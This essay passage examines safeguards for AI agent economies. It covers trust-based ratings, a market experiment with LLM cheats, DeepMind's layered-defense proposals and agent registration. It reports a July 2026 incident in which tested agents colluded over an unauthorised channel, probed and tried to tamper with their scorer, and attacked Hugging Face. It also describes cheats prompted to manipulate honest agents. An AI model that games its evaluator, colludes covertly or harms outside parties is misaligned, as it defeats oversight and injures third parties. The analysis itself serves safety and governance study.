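One remedy is to trace every account to its owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent whose many identities endorse one another until it looks like a popular, well-reviewed supplier. A rating system that can link all the endorsements to one owner can ignore them.

Tracing doesn't stop two owners from giving each other's agents high ratings, though. Nor does counting only ratings that come with a payment, because the owners can send the same dollar back and forth a hundred times and lose only the fees. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching payment records for circular payments, but the owners could hide these by making the circles longer.

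Another remedy is to base the ratings each buyer sees on agents it already has reason to trust. Suppose a buyer trusts a supplier up to $10 based on past business, and the supplier trusts a third agent up to $3. That agent belongs to an attacker with 1,000 false accounts that all vouch for one another. However much the false accounts claim to trust each other, the buyer's trust in them is limited to $3 in total, because all of it has to pass through the supplier's $3 link to the attacker. The attacker can raise the limit only by winning more trust from honest agents.

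*AgentValve* (2026) applies this principle to payments, so the limit on trust also caps a client's losses. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested related ratings on records of 66 million real payments between agents and service providers, averaging about 9 cents each. They simulated attackers who tried to manipulate the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

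These ratings make manipulation difficult but not impossible. They also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because newcomers start without links to anyone. A market that relied entirely on these ratings might protect established suppliers from new competition.

### How well does a market survive deliberate attack?

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested eight sets of market rules against agents whose only purpose was to do damage. The 18 honest agents were built on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to maximise their own benefit, with no obligation to cooperate. Each could make one of three goods, losing 1 point for each unit it made and gaining 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. Agents therefore had to barter, but either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

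The market ran for 200 rounds. Four cheats joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, bringing them to almost half the population. In the main comparison, the cheats were simple programs that never delivered. The table shows honest agents' average total score.

| Rules | How they work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 1,556 |
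| Changing partners | Agents drop bad partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Enforcement | A monitor warns, fines and suspends agents | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign deals with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees each agent's record | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to bring a case | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent pays 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

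When both agents hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. Mediation is therefore an unbreakable rule for the trades it covers, but its use is optional, and agents chose it for 58% of trades. Public reputation did worse than communication alone. Private punishment did worst, partly because each agent preferred to leave the punishing to others.

Ng and Shen then attacked mediation with cheats that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. They wrote six versions of the cheats' instructions, improving them after each test. In the most harmful version, the cheats mentioned real trades, added uncheckable claims about the partner's motives, and flooded honest agents with tempting offers. Early in the attack, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple cheats.

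This attack lowered the honest agents' score from 1,556 under simple cheats to 1,350, a 13.3% drop, and the market didn't collapse. That drop doesn't include the harm simple cheats already cause compared with a market without cheats. Ng and Shen define a mechanism as robust if honest agents score higher with it than without it under the same attack. They report the improved attacks only against mediation, so the experiment doesn't show whether mediation meets that definition.

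Each result comes from one run with one model. The first version of the attack raised the honest agents' score by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the cheats acting as extra trading partners. That gain is about as large as the 13.3% loss, so it is hard to know how much of the loss was chance.

The simulation also left out some obvious attacks. Cheats couldn't open extra accounts or tamper with the mediator, which was built into the simulation. In the enforcement version, the monitor warned any agent that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades, but the cheats always cheated, so the simulation didn't test whether an agent could profit by staying under that limit. The experiment therefore supports mediation as a way to prevent theft in trades, but it provides less evidence about agents that try to manipulate the rules.

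### When agents try to influence the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems tried to manipulate the system that judged them. Some of the problems were impossible to solve, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and helped one another cheat. Many also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

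OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

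The incident is relevant to agent economies, although it didn't happen in one. The attack hit a company that had nothing to do with the scores, so gaming a signal can cause harm outside the network that the signal regulates. An operator who watched only the agents' scores could have missed the attack.

The agents' uncertainty about the scorer also gave them a reason to investigate it. According to Greenblatt, agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it could see that they had cheated. Hidden thresholds could also give agents a reason to investigate, as could large penalties, because they make avoiding detection more valuable. If tampering lowers an agent's chance of a fine from 50% to 10%, it saves the agent an average of 252 a round under the Cournot market's 35% fine of 630, and 720 under its 100% fine of 1,800. An operator who makes up for weak detection with harsher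 fines therefore also has to protect the monitor better.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent cares about its own losses. If agents act for a group, the operator would have to penalise the group or its owner, which again requires knowing which agents belong together.

The investigators' evidence came from OpenAI and covers mainly 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 records of agents' work, although the model had taken part in the activity they were investigating and accounted for about 5% of it. According to their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them. Anyone running a market with AI judges would face the same difficulty in detecting lies every day.

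### What the two DeepMind proposals would build

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes what an agent economy would need to withstand such behavior. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a network of markets where agents trade. A sandbox economy can be permeable, meaning that it and the human economy affect each other, or largely sealed off. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

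Several proposals deal with identity and reputation. An agent could carry digital certificates, such as one from a marketplace confirming its completed sales. A buyer can check that a certificate is genuine but still has to decide whether to trust its issuer. For benefits meant for people, such as an equal starting budget, an agent's owner would have to prove that they are one particular human being, perhaps through an iris scan or links to other verified people. On the server, this would limit each person to one free allowance, however many accounts they opened.

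*Distributional AGI Safety*, which appeared three months later, adds a reason for urgency. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any task that people routinely do, and its patchwork hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. One agent might find company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Because no developer would have built this system deliberately, it might become capable enough to be dangerous without anyone noticing.

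The hypothesis is based partly on the limits of single agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. Newer models can complete longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

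This weakens the case that long tasks need a group, but not the cost argument that a cheap specialist is often good enough. The July incident also suggests that a group can be dangerous without complementary skills, since most of the activity came from copies of one model.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world, verified identities, tamper-proof records, reputation, deposits, taxes on harm |
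| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to switch the agent off |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, test attacks, tools for tracing failures |
| Regulation | Legal liability, common standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

In the market layer, each agent would have an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to its legal owner. A ledger would record its transactions and decisions so that investigators could trace harm back through a chain of agents. Before an important task, the agent would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Insulation would limit the damage if everything else failed, by making agents use monitored channels to reach the internet, financial systems or critical infrastructure. (The layer also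 includes circuit breakers.)

Insulating an agent economy makes it less useful, because it has value only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that allows this is also a possible escape route. Human reviewers could approve the most important actions, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. To keep careless agents from undercutting careful ones, their proposal includes a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, though buyers would pay extra only if they trusted the issuer.

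The agent-level safety layer consists entirely of rules for each agent, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that the market depends on those rules to be effective. They also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because its interactions are visible while a model's internal reasoning is not. That holds only for interactions on channels the operator can see, and the agents in July used a channel that nobody had authorised.

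Layers of defense are most useful if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But reputation, stakes, monitoring and legal liability all depend on knowing who an agent belongs to. An attacker with a convincing false identity might get past several of them at once, so the share of attacks that succeed could be much closer to one in ten.

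### How much of this has anyone tested?

Neither proposal reports an experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. Other studies provide evidence on individual measures. Public ratings have failed in a live registry, but trust-based ratings have worked on real payment records against simulated attackers. Fines reduced market division between two simulated firms, and mediation withstood six versions of an attack in one run each. None of these studies combined identity checks, stakes, taxes and insulation, or let attackers look for the weakest of them.

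*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilot projects, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Operators would learn more from a pilot if they paid outsiders to open false accounts, trade ratings and stay under thresholds, since ordinary users may have little reason to try these tactics.

### Who would choose the targets?

Even if agents can't game a signal, somebody has to choose the goal it rewards. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses mission economies, in which markets reward agents for progress on a public goal such as cleaner energy. The paper assumes that a democratic process has chosen the goal. It also reviews criticisms of similar policies in human economies, including that governments favour particular companies or technologies in advance and that progress on one goal can harm another.

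The paper also considers letting people's preferences set the direction. Everyone would get the same budget of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But a more capable agent might still get more for the same budget, and people without an agent would need another way to take part.

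Whoever runs the identity register, the ledger and the monitor would have great power over the market. A company or government could use them to exclude rivals, and in the worst case the agents could gain control of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk capture and regard it as a basic tension in their framework, because enforcement needs some central control, which is also what an attacker would most want. They leave open how to make that control accountable.

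Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares agents to companies, which must register so that others know whom to sue. She proposes that agents also be publicly registered, and that anyone who deals with an agent be legally required to check that its registration is valid. If an agent broke the law, a government could then revoke its registration, and the agent would quickly lose its customers.

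Registration would let a government stop an agent from doing business without having access to the agent, but it is a per-agent rule and depends on customers checking that agents are registered. The July agents weren't doing business with anyone, so losing a licence to trade wouldn't have stopped them.

Governments could decide what agents must do to stay registered through what Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. An elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable and set a required outcome, for example that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. Licensed private regulators, with specialists who can keep up with the technology, would compete to work out the technical requirements for achieving that outcome. Each AI company would choose a regulator and follow its rules.

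This arrangement can still be gamed, because AI companies have reason to choose a lenient regulator, and regulators have reason to look good on the government's measure. The government would have to check outcomes independently and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. That seems easier for accidents, which others can count, than for rare disasters, where a lenient regulator could look successful for years.

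Agents can trade across borders more easily than governments can cooperate on regulating them. Tomašev and colleagues want common international standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven, but they don't settle whether agent markets should be global or stay within countries. Hadfield's proposal could start without a treaty. If a country's businesses may deal only with registered agents and models, foreign developers have to register to reach those customers. A large country could set its own conditions this way, but developers might leave a small country's market instead. Neither country could control trade between agents that takes place entirely elsewhere.
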